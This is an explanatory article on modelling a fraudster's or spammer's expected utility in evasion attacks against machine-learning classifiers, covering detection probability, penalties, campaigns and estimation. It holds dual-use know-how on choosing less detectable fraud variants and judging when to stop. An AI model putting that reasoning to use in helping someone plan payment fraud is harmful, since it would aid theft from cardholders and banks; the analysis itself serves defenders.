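# Modelling an adversary's expected utility in evasion attacks under detection risk

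## Evasion attacks and the risk of being caught

An evasion attack changes an input to a deployed classifier so that the classifier returns the answer the attacker wants. Spammers attack email filters this way, and fraudsters attack the systems that banks use to screen payments. Most researchers study how small the change can be and still work. An older and much smaller body of work covers whether the attack is worth making, given what it costs and the consequences of being caught.

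*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) gives a simple example of card fraud, in which a detector uses only the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. A fraudster starts with a $200 payment from an Android phone. The detector classifies it as fraud, so he keeps changing the amount or the device until a version passes.

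Three things could stop the attacker. The detector might reject every version of the payment he is able to send. The changes might cost more than the payment brings in, though that looks unlikely here, since Kireev and colleagues price a change of device type at ten cents and a different payment card at about $20 in their experiments. Or he might expect someone to notice later, and expect to lose the card or more as a result. Researchers have studied the detector closely and the costs occasionally, but they have barely studied the fear of being caught afterwards.

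### How a detector decides

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, here "fraud" and "genuine". It usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold. In the notation of Kireev and colleagues, x is the list of a transaction's features, f(x) is a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier labels the transaction "fraud" when f(x) is above 1/2.

*ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing the rules in working fraud systems, describes a model that estimates the probability of fraud, followed by a set of rules that determine whether to accept the payment, raise an alert or decline it. The rules can use the features directly as well as the model's score, so a rule about large amounts may decline a payment that the model scored as safe. Rules can contradict one another, so each needs a priority.

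Lowering a detector's threshold tends to raise both its true-positive rate, the share of attacks it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of innocent inputs it wrongly flags. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tested a spam filter on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. When they counted a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed spam message, the filter missed 94 spam messages and wrongly flagged two legitimate ones, for a true-positive rate of about 80% and a false-positive rate below 0.1%. When they counted a false alarm as a thousand times as bad, the filter missed 165 spam messages and wrongly flagged one legitimate one.

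Those figures are for spam that nobody had altered to evade this filter. Dalvi and colleagues then let a simulated spammer add up to 20 words to each message, and the filter missed all 481. A true-positive rate measured on past attacks can therefore be badly wrong for future ones.

The altered message is an adversarial example, written x', and the original message is the initial input x. How easily an attacker finds a good x' depends partly on what he knows about the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about how it works but may be able to send it inputs and see either the score or only the final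 decision. Gray-box attackers fall in between. The simulated spammer above was a white-box attacker, since Dalvi and colleagues gave him the filter's full model.

The term "black-box" can suggest that an attacker knows less than is plausible. Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, point out that even an attacker with no inside knowledge knows what task the classifier performs, and must have some idea of which kinds of feature it uses, or he could not change anything that mattered. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, similarly assume that card fraudsters may know how the detector computes its features, but not its trained weights, which change over time, or the card's payment history. Because that history affects the score, for example through totals over recent purchases, the same $200 payment could pass on one card and fail on another, and the fraudster would have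 trouble telling in advance whether it will pass.

### Refused at once, recognised later

When people say that a system "detected" a fraud, they may mean that the classifier refused the payment immediately, or that somebody recognised the fraud later, through a review, an audit or a complaint from the victim, and acted on it. An attacker has reason to treat these two events very differently.

Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a card payment system that checks for fraud in two stages. The first module runs during the payment and has about a tenth of a second. It uses simple rules and models, and its designers prefer to let doubtful payments through because refusing a genuine customer is a nuisance. A large part of the fraud therefore gets past it. The second module runs after the payment, with more context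 about the card's history. It raises alerts for human investigators to check, and they block the card if they confirm the fraud. Cardholders also report payments that no part of the system had suspected, sometimes weeks later.

Detection can take days. On the real system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. A large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. These figures cover only cards with an eventually confirmed fraud, so they measure how long detection takes but not how often it happens.

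An investigator can still review a payment that the model scores as safe. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on using language models in fraud investigations, real alert systems routinely pick some transactions at random for manual review, whatever their score, to find kinds of fraud that the models miss. Investigators' findings usually go back into the system as new rules or training data, so the fraudster may lose both the card and a method that had been working.

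The detector may refuse the $200 payment with no further consequence, and the fraudster then loses the cost of the attempt but can try something else. The bank may also block the card when the detector refuses the payment. Lunghi and colleagues model it this way, so one verdict stops both the payment and the card. If the payment passes, the bank may discover the fraud a week later, or nobody may ever discover it. A test that records only whether x' got past the classifier counts the last two outcomes as successes.

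Here, "detection" means any case in which the defender recognises an attempt as malicious and acts on it, immediately or later. A refusal with no further consequences is therefore a detection with a penalty of zero. The detection probability, p, includes detection by investigators, random reviews and cardholders reading their statements, as well as by the real-time classifier, so it is not the same as the classifier's true-positive rate.

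Lunghi and colleagues suggest that late detection matters little to a fraudster for a single payment, because humans look at only a few suspicious transactions and an attack succeeds if it gets past the automatic checks. They also give the fraudster a limited set of cards, which the bank may block over time, and conclude that he has to make as many frauds succeed as he can from the beginning. I see no contradiction, since the first claim is only about a single payment.

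Blocking a card after a fraudulent payment prevents further use of the card but does not undo the payment. Nguyen and colleagues found that many first frauds were followed very quickly by further transactions on the same card, which fits experts' view that fraudsters hurry to use a card while it still works. The penalty also depends on the attacker, because someone acting through an account in his own name may have much more to lose than someone with a $20 stolen card.

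### From costs to distances and back

Biggio and Roli date the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which both sides have payoffs. The spammer gains utility when a spam message passes, loses some with every change he makes, and receives a negative payoff when the filter classifies his message as spam. He looks for the set of changes that would get the message through with the smallest loss of utility, and makes them only if that loss is less than the difference between the payoff for passing and the payoff for failing.

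Research on evasion therefore included a loss from being caught from the start, but the loss had little effect. Dalvi and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments, where a message that passed was worth 20 to the spammer and one that failed was worth nothing. Even a large loss would not have deterred him, because the model lets him disguise the message or send it as it is, but not withhold it. A larger loss instead makes him willing to spend more on the disguise. If passing is worth 20 and failing costs him 10, for example, he will spend up to 30, and may end up worse off than if he had sent nothing.

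Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates this spammer. When the spammer added words, it missed 93 of the 481 spam messages, while the ordinary filter missed them all, and it raised no false alarms. The result depends on each side knowing the other's payoffs, which they admitted was unlikely in practice. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) objected mainly to that assumption in *Adversarial classification*, and modelled the defender as unsure of the attacker's payoffs and beliefs.

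*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier. The attacker sends test messages to an account behind the filter, sees which ones the filter blocks, and searches for the lowest-cost message that passes. Lowd and Meek counted the tests but attached no penalty to them. They noted that other domains might differ, and that a card fraudster who forgoes certain purchases may be less likely to be detected but may also earn less. They left open what an attacker could learn where any test would be prohibitively expensive. Card fraud looks like such a domain because, as Lunghi and colleagues stress, every test is a live transaction.

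Research then mostly stopped modelling the attacker's costs. From 2013, Christian Szegedy and others showed that tiny changes to an image could make a deep neural network misclassify it. By Biggio and Roli's account, they had been trying to understand what such networks learn and had expected to need visible changes. They searched for the altered image x' that was mathematically closest to the original x but received a different label. Later work commonly used a distance-based threat model, which lets the attacker make any change within a maximum distance, the perturbation budget ε. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, since the original image work was not meant as a security assessment.

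The distance between the original and altered inputs did serve as a rough proxy for detection risk, since a person who can't see a change won't raise the alarm. Lunghi and colleagues observe that attacks on images generally rest on this assumption, but that it makes little sense for card payments, most of which no human inspects.

Researchers have returned to modelling the attacker's costs mainly in work on tabular data, meaning records with named fields such as amount, device and income. Kireev and colleagues replaced the distance budget with a budget in money. More recently, *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) rated phishing detectors by the minimum cost of evading them, and found that a more accurate model was no harder to evade in the median case as long as low-cost changes remained available. The return to costs is far from complete, and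 *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) still limits its attacker to a distance of 0.05, although it forbids changes to fields such as date of birth.

### A proposal of a few sentences

Replacing distance with cost removes the one part of the older threat model that represented, however poorly, the risk of being noticed. Kireev and colleagues saw this and suggested a way to put the risk back. Their attacker already weighs the gain from a successful attack against its cost. They write that the modeller can add other concerns, such as detection, to this calculation by measuring them in the same units. The attacker could estimate the probability of being detected, perhaps from public statistics, and subtract the expected loss from the gain.

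They give the idea a few sentences and do not test it. None of the attackers in their experiments runs any risk of detection.

The sentences don't fully define the probability of detection or the loss it causes. In their set-up the attacker can query the classifier before he attacks, so he already knows that x' will pass. The probability he estimates must therefore be the chance that somebody recognises the attempt later, not the chance of a refusal, and it has to come from a different source. They also describe what he subtracts as the expected value of "attack failure due to detection", which could mean only the gain he fails to collect, or that gain plus a penalty such as a blocked account. Public statistics are also a problem, because they average over careful and careless fraudsters.

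Kireev and colleagues note that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, not their exact value, because a system that withstands an attacker with low costs will also withstand one with higher costs. The same caution applies to the attacker's fear of being caught, because a bank that overestimates this fear will assume that some fraudsters are deterred when they are going to attack anyway.

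## Writing the attacker's expected utility

Kireev and colleagues define the utility of an attack as the gain minus the cost:

u = g − c

If an x' passes the classifier, their attacker uses it only if its utility is at least τ (tau), a margin of zero or more. With τ = 0 he accepts any attack that at least breaks even, while with τ = 50 he requires a utility of at least $50.

Suppose the fraudster needs a different card to get his $200 payment past the detector, and the card costs $20. Then g = 200, c = 20, and the attack is worth $180 to him. This figure is the same whether or not anybody recognises the fraud next week.

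To include detection, suppose he also loses L = $1,000 if the bank detects the fraud, whether or not the payment goes through. This number is illustrative, and far too high for someone who risks only a stolen card. Estimating realistic values of p and L is a separate problem.

Formulas and figures below that come without a named source are original derivations from these definitions. They have no empirical test behind them.

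### If detection forfeits the gain

Suppose the bank recognises the fraud before the goods leave the warehouse, cancels the payment and closes the account. There are two possible outcomes:

- With probability 1 − p, nobody detects the fraud. The attacker receives g and has spent c, which leaves him with $180.
- With probability p, the bank detects it. He has still spent c, receives nothing and loses L, which leaves him $1,020 worse off.

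Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected utility:

EU = (1 − p)(g − c) + p(−c − L) = (1 − p)g − c − pL

The cost c is not multiplied by a probability in the final form, because the attacker pays it whether or not he is detected. At p = 0.05 the attack is worth 190 − 20 − 50 = $120 on average. At p = 0.10 it is worth $60, and at p = 0.20 he expects to lose $60.

The break-even detection probability p* is the value at which EU is zero:

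p* = (g − c)/(g + L) = 180/1,200 = 0.15

The denominator is the difference between the two outcomes, $180 and −$1,020. Each extra percentage point of detection probability therefore costs this attacker $12.

Setting L to zero gives a simpler formula that appears in some models of cyberattacks. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) give the attacker a payoff of b(1 − p) − c, where b is the benefit of a successful attack, and conclude that attacking a defended target is unprofitable once p exceeds 1 − c/b. For the $200 payment, that threshold is 0.90. A defender who can only block attacks would have to stop nine in ten to make the attack unprofitable, but about one in seven is enough if detection also carries a $1,000 penalty.

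### If the attacker keeps the gain

If detection comes after the fraudster has received the goods, it costs him L but does not take back g:

EU = g − c − pL

p* = (g − c)/L = 180/1,000 = 0.18

The gap between 0.15 and 0.18 looks small, but only because L is much larger than g in this example. With smaller penalties the timing of detection matters a great deal:

| Loss on detection, L | p* if detection forfeits the gain | p* if the attacker keeps the gain |
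|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.90 | none |
| $20 | 0.82 | none |
| $180 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| $1,000 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| $5,000 | 0.035 | 0.036 |

"None" means the attack is profitable even if detection is certain. A fraudster who keeps $200 worth of goods and loses a $20 card has no reason to care about late detection, at least for a single payment. To deter him, the bank has to detect the fraud earlier or find a larger penalty, because detecting more of these frauds at the same late stage won't make them unprofitable.

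Real systems detect some frauds in time to stop the goods and others too late. If a detected attacker loses, on average, a share r of the gain, then EU = g − c − p(rg + L), and p* = (g − c)/(rg + L). In the running example, if half of all detections are in time and L is the same for early and late ones, p* is about 0.164.

### Becker's model of crime

The general form of this calculation comes from economics. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using their time and other resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose, so a theory of crime needs no special account of criminal psychology.

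Becker put the formula in a footnote. The offence brings an income Y, which includes any non-monetary satisfaction, and conviction brings a punishment with a monetary equivalent of f:

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

The function U converts money into utility, and its shape expresses the offender's attitude to risk. These calculations assume throughout that the attacker is risk-neutral, which reduces the formula to Y − pf. Substituting g − c for Y and L for f gives the formula for an attacker who keeps the gain. Becker's p is narrower than the one used here because it is the probability of conviction, and a bank can close an account without a conviction.

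Becker's comparison with other activities also suggests a way to interpret τ, which Kireev and colleagues treat as the profit the attacker wants. If he could earn $50 by spending the same time on something else, he has a reason to want at least $50 from the attack.

*An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2011) restates the model with a single fine F that covers everything the offender loses when caught. In its theft example, the authorities impound the stolen goods, worth b, and impose a further penalty f, so F = b + f. This is the case where detection forfeits the gain, but with no attack cost. A fine of b/p is enough to deter a risk-neutral offender. In the running example, with p = 0.05 and the net benefit of $180 in place of b, that fine is $3,600. If the bank recovers the $200, the remaining penalty L has to be $3,400. Otherwise,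 L has to be the full $3,600.

Becker found that raising p deters a risk-neutral offender as much as raising f by the same percentage. The same holds for L only if the attacker keeps his gain when detected. If he forfeits a $200 gain, doubling p from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers his expected payoff by $60, while doubling L from $1,000 to $2,000 lowers it by $50, because a higher p also makes him lose the gain more often.

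Security researchers often write the attacker's payoff in a more compact form. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assign one payoff to an undetected attack and another to a detected one, and the intruder does not attack if his expected payoff is negative. In the running example, these payoffs are 180 and −1,020, or 180 and −820 if the attacker keeps the gain when detected. But they require the payoff on detection to be negative, which excludes the fraudster who loses only a $20 card and still profits. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) keeps the terms separate. Its attacker's payoff is the reward for compromised assets, minus the cost of his actions, minus a constant multiplied by the defender's confidence of detection. Detection does not reduce the reward, so this has the same form as g − c − pL, although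 a confidence score is not necessarily a probability.

### What the attacker can afford to spend

Kireev and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker cannot change the gain by changing the input. Every version of the $200 payment is then worth $200 to him. The condition g − c ≥ τ becomes a spending limit:

c ≤ g − τ

This spending limit, ε(x), depends on the initial input x but not on the fraudster's modified version x'. At τ = 0, the fraudster will spend up to $200 to get a $200 payment through, and up to $2,000 for a $2,000 payment.

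If detection forfeits the gain, the limit falls to

c ≤ g − p(g + L) − τ

With τ = 0 and p = 0.05, the attacker's expected payoff before the cost of the attack is 200 − 60 = $140, or $150 if he keeps the gain when detected. If he loses the gain, the payoff falls to $20 at p = 0.15, which equals the price of the card. Above p = 1/6 the payoff is negative, so he would refuse even a free attack.

The new limit also makes small payments unattractive. At p = 0.05 and L = 1,000, it equals 95% of the payment, minus $50, which is negative for any payment below about $53. An attacker described only by g − c would take such a payment if disguising it cost ten cents, but an attacker with $1,000 at stake would not. Leaving out detection therefore overstates how much the attacker would spend to disguise any payment, and the overstatement is proportionally largest for small payments.

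As long as p is the same for every version of an input, this only changes the budget. The methods of Kireev and colleagues already allow a different limit for each initial input, so a modeller could use the lower limit without changing anything else.

### A campaign that ends at the first detection

Now suppose an attacker repeats identical attempts until one is detected, and each attempt is detected independently with probability p. Let V be the value of the whole campaign when the attacker forfeits the gain from the detected attempt.

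The attacker makes one attempt, worth (1 − p)g − c − pL on average. With probability 1 − p he is then back where he started, with a campaign worth V still ahead of him:

V = (1 − p)g − c − pL + (1 − p)V

Solving for V gives

V = [(1 − p)g − c − pL]/p

At p = 0.05, the campaign's expected value is 120/0.05 = $2,400. The campaign lasts 20 attempts on average, of which 19 succeed, so the attacker collects $3,800, spends $400 and loses $1,000 once, which also comes to $2,400. At p = 0.15, the expected value is zero, as it is for a single attempt.

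V always has the same sign as the expected utility of one attempt, because it is that utility multiplied by the average number of attempts, 1/p, which is positive. Repeating an attack therefore doesn't change whether it makes or loses money on average. This assumes the attempts are identical. If the bank learns from each one and p rises, the attacker should stop before p passes p*. If early attempts teach him something useful, he may accept a loss on them.

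V is much more sensitive to p than the value of a single attempt is. Halving p from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the value of one attempt from $120 to $150, but it raises the value of the campaign from $2,400 to $6,000, because the attacker makes more on each attempt and gets twice as many attempts. A defender who looks only at p* would see no difference between these detection rates, since neither deters the attacker.

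Detection can also erase earlier gains, for example when a platform freezes a seller's accumulated balance. A version of this is known in mathematics as the burglar's problem, in which a burglar must decide when to retire and loses everything he has taken so far if he is caught. Christensen and Irle (2017), in *An Elementary Method for the Explicit Solution of Multidimensional Optimal Stopping Problems*, treat it as one of a class of problems in which it is optimal to stop as soon as one more attempt would not increase the expected payoff.

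With attack costs and a penalty added, that rule has a neat form. If the attacker has an unprotected balance of S, one more attempt puts S at risk as well, so it pays only if

(1 − p)g − c − pL > pS

At p = 0.05 he should stop once the balance reaches $2,400, which is 12 successful payments. V is also $2,400, but it measures expected profit. The first attempt still pays only if p is below 0.15, since he has no balance to lose yet.

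### When some versions are riskier than others

So far p has been the same for every version of the payment. This is unlikely to hold in practice, since two versions can both pass the automatic classifier and look very different to an investigator. Suppose the attacker has three versions that pass, with the following invented detection probabilities, and that detection forfeits the gain:

| Version of the $200 payment | Cost | p | One attempt | Campaign |
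|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different device type | $0.10 | 0.17 | −$4.10 | −$24 |
| Different card | $20 | 0.05 | $120 | $2,400 |
| More elaborate disguise | $80 | 0.02 | $96 | $4,800 |

An attacker who minimises cost would change the device type and lose money on average. He does best to use the different card for a single payment and to pay for the more elaborate disguise in a campaign, because the disguise lets him continue for longer. A version that is worth using for one attempt is also worth using in a campaign, and vice versa, but the best version can differ between the two.

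A fixed budget can't reproduce these choices. The expected utility is now

EU(x') = g − c(x, x') − p(x')(g + L)

Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from the gain, which leaves a gain net of risk of g − p(x')(g + L). Although every version is a $200 payment, this net gain is −$4 for the different device type, $140 for the different card and $176 for the elaborate disguise. The gain is therefore no longer constant, so the problem cannot be reduced to one spending limit per initial input. A limit of $140, calculated for p = 0.05, would wrongly admit the different device type, which costs only ten cents but has a negative net gain.

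The problem also affects how a modeller searches for attacks. The search algorithm of Kireev and colleagues changes one feature at a time and discards any version that costs more than the limit. They assume that costs are modular, meaning that each changed feature adds its own positive cost to the total. Further changes can then only raise the cost, so the search can safely discard a version that is already over the limit. Risk, however, can fall when another feature changes. The ten-cent version is a bad attack, but changing the card as well might lower p to 0.05 and make it a good one. A search that had discarded the ten-cent version for its low expected utility would miss the better one.

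The old budget is still a useful upper limit. Because p cannot be negative, a version that costs more than g − τ is not worth using, whatever its risk. A classifier that withstands every attack within that budget therefore also withstands this attacker, though it may provide more protection than the defender needs.

Kireev and colleagues tested what happens when the gain varies, though not because of detection. In an experiment on card transactions, they let the attacker change the payment amount, which they count as his gain. Raising it by $1 cost him $1. Results for undefended models and for models trained against a cost-bounded attacker were much the same as with a constant gain. Every model trained against a utility-bounded attacker still resisted better than an undefended one, but some trained with a large τ, which should be the weaker defence, resisted better than models trained with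 a small τ. Kireev and colleagues suspect this is because the training had assumed a constant gain.

This is only weak reassurance for a model with detection risk. In the earlier case, an extra dollar of gain cost a dollar, so raising the amount could help the attacker get past the classifier but could never directly increase his profit. With detection risk, one percentage point of p is worth $12 in the running example, and a change that lowers p by a point need not cost $12.

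### Several checks on one payment

Detection risks for changed features can't simply be added up the way costs can. Suppose a payment has to get past three independent checks, each with a 5% chance of detecting it. The chance of escaping all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, so p is about 0.143. Adding the risks gives 0.15, which would put the attacker exactly at break-even, when he actually expects to make about $9. The error is small for small risks but grows quickly. For ten independent checks at 20% each, the risks add up to 2, while the true probability of detection is about 0.89.

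The negative natural logarithm of the chance of escaping, −ln(1 − p), does add. Lin and colleagues use it for an intruder who picks a route through a network of sensors. They give each link the weight −ln(1 − p), so the route with the smallest total weight is the one on which he is most likely to escape detection. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds this route quickly.

An attacker who also pays for each change cannot use the shortcut directly. All routes to a given target have the same payoffs in the model of Lin and colleagues, so only the chance of escape matters. If W is the total of the logarithmic weights, the fraudster's expected utility is

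EU = (g + L)e^(−W) − L − c

Costs add up in c and risks add up in W, but the two totals can't be combined into a single sum because expected utility depends on W through an exponential. A search therefore has to track both.

Independence is a strong assumption. Two checks may rely on the same data, in which case a payment that gets past one is likely to get past the other. If each detects 10% of attacks, p is 0.19 when they are independent and 0.10 when they always catch the same attacks. In the running example, the attacker has an expected loss of $48 in the first case and an expected profit of $60 in the second. A defender who wrongly treats the checks as independent could believe he has deterred this attacker when he hasn't.

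Lin and colleagues give an example in which no additive weights work. An intruder passes through two stages and chooses between two branches at each. The defender tosses a coin and places perfect sensors either on branch 0 at both stages or on branch 1 at both stages. An intruder who takes the same branch twice escapes half the time, and one who switches never escapes. Each branch, taken alone, is watched half the time, so multiplying the escape probabilities for the two stages would wrongly give every route a one-in-four chance of escape.

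### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count the lost gain twice. In the theft example of Dhami and al-Nowaihi, the fine F already includes the value of the impounded goods. A modeller who uses this F of $1,200 as L in the formula with (1 − p)g subtracts the $200 gain twice, once through the probability and again through the penalty. The break-even probability then comes out as 180/1,400, or about 0.13, instead of the correct 0.15. For any p between those values, the modeller wrongly predicts that the attacker will stay away.

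A related error is to write the expected utility as (1 − p)(g − c) − pL, which subtracts the attack cost c only when the attack goes undetected. The fraudster spends his $20 whether or not he is caught. In the running example, this error raises p* only from 0.150 to 0.153, but it matters more when c is a large part of g.

The values of p and L must also describe the same events. Suppose the bank refuses 10% of payments with no further consequence. It later detects another 5% in time to stop the goods and closes the account, which costs the attacker $1,000. If p counts both kinds of detection, it is 0.15, but the average loss per detection is only about $333. With these values the attack is worth $100, whereas using p = 0.15 with L = $1,000 would wrongly make it worth nothing.

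Similarly, p has to be the probability of detection on a single attempt. At 5% per attempt, a fraudster who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of being detected at least once. A statistic on the share of fraudsters whom banks eventually catch might therefore be 64%, and using that figure as p in the single-attempt formula would turn a profit of $120 into a loss of about $590.

For a single attempt, L can reasonably include the money that a burnt method would have earned later. In the campaign formula, V already includes those earnings, and they stop when the campaign stops. L should then include only additional losses, such as a fine or money frozen in the account.

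Finally, all the terms must be in the same unit, and g must be what the attacker receives. Kireev and colleagues use the full transaction amount as the gain from card fraud, which is too high if the fraudster has to resell the goods at a discount. If he gets half their price, g is $100 and p* falls from 0.15 to about 0.07. In their experiment on Twitter bots, the gain is the account's number of followers but the costs are in dollars, so subtracting the costs from the gain makes sense only if a follower is worth a dollar. Adding a loss on detection in dollars would make the result depend even more on the assumed value of a follower.

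## Estimating the chance of detection and the loss it brings

The values p = 0.05 and L = $1,000 in the running example are illustrative. In practice, a fraudster has to estimate both, and so does a defender who wants to predict what he will do. The fraudster decides whether to attack based on what he believes p to be, so the defender needs to know that belief to predict an attack. To predict how much the fraudster will make, the defender also needs to know the true value of p.

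### Public statistics

Kireev and colleagues suggest public statistics as a source for p, but the main official figures on card fraud don't contain it. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that the industry stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, but this doesn't mean that p = 0.70.

One problem is that the figure measures money rather than attempts. Suppose a bank stops 10 of 100 fraudulent payments of £20 and 9 of 10 fraudulent payments of £1,000. It has stopped 77% of the money but only 17% of the attempts. A fraudster who sends small payments would badly overestimate his risk if he relied on the 77% figure.

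A stopped payment may also bring no penalty. If p is 0.70 and L is zero, the $200 attack is still worth $40 on average. With the same p and L = $1,000, the expected loss is $660, but that would be right only if every refusal cost the attacker $1,000.

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* counts about 17 million fraudulent payments among 111 billion made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, or 0.015%. This is the share of payments that were fraudulent, whereas p is the share of frauds that someone detects. The report includes only frauds that somebody recognised, so we can't tell from the count how many went undetected. A platform's count of removed fake accounts likewise leaves out the ones it missed.

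Averages also hide large differences between attacks. In the same data, 0.068% of remote card payments were fraudulent but only 0.003% of those made in person. The fraud rate by value was about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the EEA than for domestic payments.

Even a comparison between groups can mislead. European rules often require strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves their identity in two independent ways. Card payments with this check had lower fraud rates, but credit transfers with it had higher ones, which could be misread as evidence that the check increases fraud. The EBA and ECB think the rates were higher probably because banks apply the check to riskier or larger transfers.

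Finally, the counts lag behind the attacks. UK Finance records a loss when someone confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what happened. For a new kind of attack, the most recent cases are most likely to be missing.

### Other attackers' accounts

An attacker may ask other attackers about the risk of detection, but he'll mostly hear from those who are still operating. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters each make 20 attempts with a true detection probability of 5%. About 358 of them will have no detections. If they are the only ones who talk about their results, a newcomer hears of more than 7,000 attempts with no detections and concludes that the risk is close to zero.

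News reports have the opposite bias, because police publicise arrests while undetected frauds go unreported. The two biases may not cancel out, because an attacker may give one source more weight than the other.

Other people's accounts also describe methods that may no longer work. A defender who learns of a method can block it, so its past success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

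### A stand-in model

A more technical attacker could build or borrow a model that does a similar job to the defender's, and use its score to estimate how suspicious each version x' of the payment looks. The advantage over statistics is that each x' gets its own estimate rather than an average over all fraud.

But it estimates only the chance that an automated model would flag the attack, and leaves out whatever people notice later. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026), which studies attacks on training data rather than evasion, notes that researchers have no generally agreed definition of detection risk.

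Choosing the version with the lowest estimated p also tends to make the attacker underestimate his risk. Suppose he has ten versions, each with a true p of 0.10, and the model's errors are spread evenly between −0.05 and +0.05. The lowest estimate will be about 0.06 on average. If he pays $20 for that version, he expects to make $109, but the true expected value is $60. The more versions he compares, the more likely he is to choose one whose risk the model has underestimated.

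### What a clean record shows

The attacker's own record avoids some of these problems, since it concerns his method and his target. Suppose he has made n attempts without being detected. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of detection, the probability of this is (1 − p)^n.

A 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

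(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 20 undetected attempts in a row, the bound is about 0.15 (0.139 without the approximation), almost the same as the break-even probability in the running example. Twenty attempts are therefore only just enough to rule out, at this level of confidence, that the attack loses money on average. If L were $5,000, the attacker would need about 86 undetected attempts.

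A risk-neutral attacker doesn't need this much certainty, because his expected utility from one attempt depends only on his average estimate of p. If he began by thinking every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely, his average after n clean attempts is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.045 after 20. He would expect to make $125 on the next attempt and would carry on, even though the upper bound shows that his estimate could be too low.

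A clean record is even weaker evidence when detection is delayed. In the card system Nguyen and colleagues measured, only 30% of the defrauded cards that were eventually blocked were blocked within a day. If the fraudster made all 20 payments yesterday and the same timing applies, only about 30% of eventual detections would have happened by now, so the upper bound rises from 0.139 to about 0.46.

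The attempts may not be independent either. If nobody has looked at an account, twenty payments from it are closer to one observation than to twenty. If the bank has since retrained its model or hired more investigators, the old record doesn't measure the current risk.

### Blind and informed attackers

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares attackers who differ in how much they know about the defence. The attackers are already inside a computer network and want to reach a valuable target, and the defender places a fixed number of detectors on the network. An informed attacker sees where the detectors are, a blind one treats every possible placement as equally likely, and a third kind has partial information.

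In the simplest example, the attacker can take one of two short routes or a long one. He has an 80% chance of completing a short route before the defender returns, and a 35% chance of completing the long one. The defender guards one of four points on the routes. The informed attacker picks an unguarded short route and succeeds 80% of the time. The blind attacker gives each point a one-in-four chance of being guarded, so he estimates his chance of success on a short route as 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

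That is only what the adversary expects. A defender who can predict which short route he will take can guard it and stop him every time.

Kouam and Rass assume that their attackers only want to reach the target, so even the blind one always tries. Adding the payoffs from the running example widens the gap. The informed attacker expects to make 0.80 × 200 − 20 = $140. If the blind one takes the one-in-four chance as his probability of detection, he expects to lose about $150 and stays away. Hiding the defence therefore lowers the success rate of attackers who only care about success, and it can stop those who have something to lose from attacking at all.

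On larger networks, the value of information depended on how many good routes the attacker had. In the network of an industrial transport robot, most routes passed through a few bottlenecks, and the best defence and the results were the same for all three kinds of attacker. In a larger test network with several independent routes, the best defences differed. By analogy, knowing how a bank detects fraud should matter most to a fraudster who can choose among several workable versions of the payment.

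The model assumes that a detector never misses, which Kouam and Rass acknowledge may be unrealistic. It also assumes that even the "blind" attacker knows how many detectors there are and where they could be. A card fraudster usually doesn't know this, and his lack of information doesn't determine the probability of detection, p. He gets p = 0.50 if he treats "detected" and "not detected" as equally likely, but p = 0.67 if he treats "refused", "detected later" and "never detected" as equally likely.

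### Perceived risk and severity

Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, surveyed residents of large US urban counties and found essentially no relationship between residents' beliefs about punishment for ordinary crime and the actual levels of punishment where they lived. If the same is true of fraudsters, a bank that doubles its detection rate may reduce its losses without deterring anyone, at least at first.

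*Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System* (Lochner, 2007) used US surveys that followed young men over time. Those who committed crimes without being arrested lowered their estimates of the chance of arrest, and those who were arrested raised them. Arrests of unrelated people had little effect. This suggests that attackers rely more on their own clean records than on official statistics, even though those records may be short.

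*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a review by Nagin (2013), concludes from the evidence that the chance of being caught matters more than the size of the punishment. The formula for a risk-neutral attacker predicts only a small difference between the two effects when L is much larger than g. In Becker's model, offenders respond more strongly to p than to the punishment only if they like risk. Another explanation is that offenders give little weight to a punishment months or years away.

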